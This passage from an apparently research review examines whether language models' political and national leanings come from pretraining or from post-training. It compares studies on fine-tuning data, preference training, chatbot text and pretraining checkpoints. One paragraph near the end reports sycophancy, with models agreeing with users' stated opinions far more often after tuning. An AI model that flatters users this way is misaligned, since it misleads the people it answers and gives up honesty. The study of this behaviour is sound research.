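These counts show whether a score changed, not how far or in which direction. For example, when the researchers trained Gemma on the classification task, the neutral data barely changed its social score, while the political data clearly changed it. The comparison also doesn't test whether left-wing text moves a model left and right-wing text moves it right.

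A bigger limit is that all four starting models were instruct versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3, which the paper calls "base" because the researchers had not yet fine-tuned them. These models could already answer questions, so their shifts after fine-tuning don't show what happens when a true base model first learns to answer questions.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, started from true base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They fine-tuned each model on example answers from either WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks. At regular points during training, each model answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

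The same base model took different stances depending on the fine-tuning data. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points within the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The difference reflects the training examples, since 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

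This fits poorly with pure inheritance, which predicts that both datasets would bring out the same stance. But it also isn't clear evidence that tuning creates a left lean. WildChat may have taught the model to hedge, which would hide an inherited lean without removing it. Alpaca's examples were supportive across topics, so the model may have learned to speak well of whatever it was asked about.

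Bhatia and colleagues also applied three methods of preference training to the tuned models and report that this usually changed the models' stances little. In popular preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in style rather than in the side they take. On climate change, however, two of the three methods raised the supportive share by 20 and 27 points. When the researchers built a dataset whose preferred answers always took one side, direct preference optimisation could move the model's stance on immigration by about 50 points.

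In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on answers to Pew poll questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. The training mixtures ranged from all Republican answers to all Democratic ones. Their agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the Democratic majority, excluding answers that match neither party. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score varied from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on the mixture.

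The models also exaggerated the mixture, so a modest Democratic majority in the examples became a larger one in the answers. On questions the examples hadn't covered, the answers moved in the same direction but not as far. So supervised tuning can easily give a base model a lean or replace one it inherited. Ordinary developers don't train on thousands of partisan poll answers, but the effect might matter for Olmo 3, whose example answers contain six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

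After training on an even mixture, most of the models scored close to 0.5. A strong inherited lean might have survived this training and kept the score above 0.5. But an even mixture also teaches balance, so the models may have started with no lean or lost one during training.

Before any tuning, the three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) picked the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the questions. Liu and colleagues didn't treat these answers as evidence of the models' values, which seems right. Such a strong preference for the first option would also hide most of a political lean when researchers average over answer orders. With two options, a model that picks the first one 95 per cent of the time can't have an average stance stronger than 0.10 on the scale from −1 to 1.

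### A base model that answers clearly

The strongest case that training after pretraining creates a model's leanings involves disputes between countries, not left-right politics. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave base and chat models from seven developers short accounts of such disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft. They asked the models which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the order of the countries and their roles, and kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which most models named different countries for the two questions.

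Here six of the seven base models put at least 99 per cent of their probability on the two permitted answers, so failure to answer can't explain a neutral result from any of those six. The seventh, Mistral 7B, put almost none there. The Qwen 2.5 base model scored −0.15 on a log-odds scale where positive scores favour China, which is not significantly different from zero. Its chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. If the chat version had inherited this preference, the base model would have shown a weaker form of it on this scale, but it didn't.

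The results for the other families are less clear than the title suggests. All the base models except GLM 4, which behaved unusually, scored slightly against China, from −0.15 to −0.73. A score of −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1, a noticeable preference. The chat models from the three Western developers moved further in the same direction, so chat training looks more likely to have strengthened an existing tilt than to have created one.

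Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences their test didn't detect. Still, the Qwen result shows that post-training can give a model a strong national preference that doesn't appear in its base version, even when the base version answers in the right format. Nobody appears to have found an equally clear example of this with left-right preferences.

### Have newer base models learned to answer like chatbots?

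A third possible explanation is that recent base models learn a lean from earlier chatbots. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people have posted many chatbot answers online, and developers now write some pretraining data with chat models. Given a question followed by a space for an answer, a new base model may predict what a chatbot would write. If earlier chatbots leaned left because of their post-training, the new base model would reproduce that lean before its own post-training began. Its chat version would then seem to have inherited the lean from pretraining, even though post-training first created it.

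Developers also add instruction-style text on purpose. Ceron and colleagues list FLAN, a large collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers, among the pretraining sources of OLMo 2. Their topic analysis suggests that Olmo 3's midtraining data also includes instruction-style text. One of the 20 most common topics among the left-leaning documents in that data has "user", "assistant", "climate" and "sustainable" among its keywords, and it isn't among the most common topics in the main pretraining data. The topic sorting is rough, though, because another topic with "assistant" and "user" as keywords appears in the Pile, which dates from 2020.

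GLM 4 may be an extreme case. Its base model had much stronger preferences between countries than the other six base models, and post-training reduced them instead of increasing them. Bladon and Bent suspect that its developers had already trained the base model on instruction-style data, but they couldn't confirm this from the public release.

Qwen2.5 may also have learned from chat models, since its developers used them to prepare its pretraining data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* suggests this may be why the Qwen base model responded to biasing cues differently from the other four base models, but its comparison couldn't test the idea. If the Qwen base model did learn from chat models, it didn't learn the strong preference for China that Bladon and Bent found in the chat version.

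The three model families that Ceron and colleagues tested allow a rough check of the chatbot explanation. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which contains no ChatGPT text, and had the fewest significant stances. That fits the explanation, but Pythia is also the oldest of the three models and gave many invalid answers. Falcon2 is more informative. It had as many significant stances as Olmo 3, even though one of its training sources, RefinedWeb, appeared in mid-2023, when there was still little chatbot text on the web. Chatbot text is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless Falcon2's other training sources contained a lot of it.

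Other results suggest that newer base models don't simply behave like assistants. Llama 3.1 8B wrote in partisan voices where Tam's chat version stayed neutral, and the Qwen3 and OLMo 2 base models that nearly always picked the first option weren't answering as a good assistant would. Assistant-like behaviour also doesn't prove that a base model was trained on chatbot text. The first LLaMA base model sometimes refuses harmful requests, although its training text dates from before ChatGPT.

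A cleaner test would ask one base model the same question in different layouts. If the model's lean comes from chatbot text, the lean should be stronger when the prompt looks like a chat with an assistant than when it looks like a newspaper poll or a form for voters to fill in. A lean learned from ordinary political writing should appear in all three. Developers could also remove chatbot text from a pretraining dataset and train a small model on the rest, which would be expensive but would test the cause directly.

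### Following a model through pretraining

Researchers could also look for when a lean appears. The developers of Pythia and Olmo have released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. No study appears to have used them to track whether a model's answers lean left or right, but several have tracked related behaviour.

The largest study, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), measured social stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints. It used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or so, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. This works for any language model because the model doesn't have to answer a question.

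OLMo 2 1B's preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level through midtraining and post-training, with small shifts for some kinds of stereotype. The preference was also stronger for word pairs that occurred together more often in the training text. For stereotypes, the evidence clearly favours the view that chat models inherit the preference from their base models.

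Political stances may develop differently from stereotypes. A stereotype can come from a simple association between two words, whereas a view on budget cuts has to stay consistent across many different wordings and arguments. Political writing also contains a lot of text from each side, so the associations may partly cancel out.

The study also shows why early checkpoints are hard to test with questionnaires. When Yahia and colleagues tried a question-answering test of stereotypes, checkpoints from before midtraining often failed to give a valid answer, even when given five worked examples. Models may therefore gain some of the ability to answer during midtraining, before any post-training. Ceron and colleagues tested Olmo 3 base only after midtraining, so their results don't show whether its stances were measurable earlier.

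Chance in training can also affect a model's biases. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Their overall stereotype scores were very similar, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, but their scores on stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points. Each base model in the political studies comes from a single training run, so a weak stance on one issue could be partly due to chance.

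Flattery also appears before tuning and becomes more common afterwards. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the base models of three families agreed with the user's stated opinion in 71 to 72 per cent of the answers that took a clear side, and the final models did so in 92 to 94 per cent. Random answers would agree about half the time.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Directions extracted early in pretraining could already steer the model, and they still worked after post-training, although the directions kept changing as training continued. A political direction might develop in a similar way, but finding one wouldn't show which side the model prefers.

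The sentence-pair method seems the most promising way to measure a preference. A researcher could compare the probability a model assigns to "The government should raise taxes on the rich" with the probability it assigns when "cut" replaces "raise", using many topics and wordings and correcting for how common each word is. If the preference comes from ordinary text, it should appear early in pretraining and remain. If it comes from chatbot text, it should grow when developers add assistant-style data, often in midtraining. If fine-tuning creates it, it should stay near zero until supervised fine-tuning begins.
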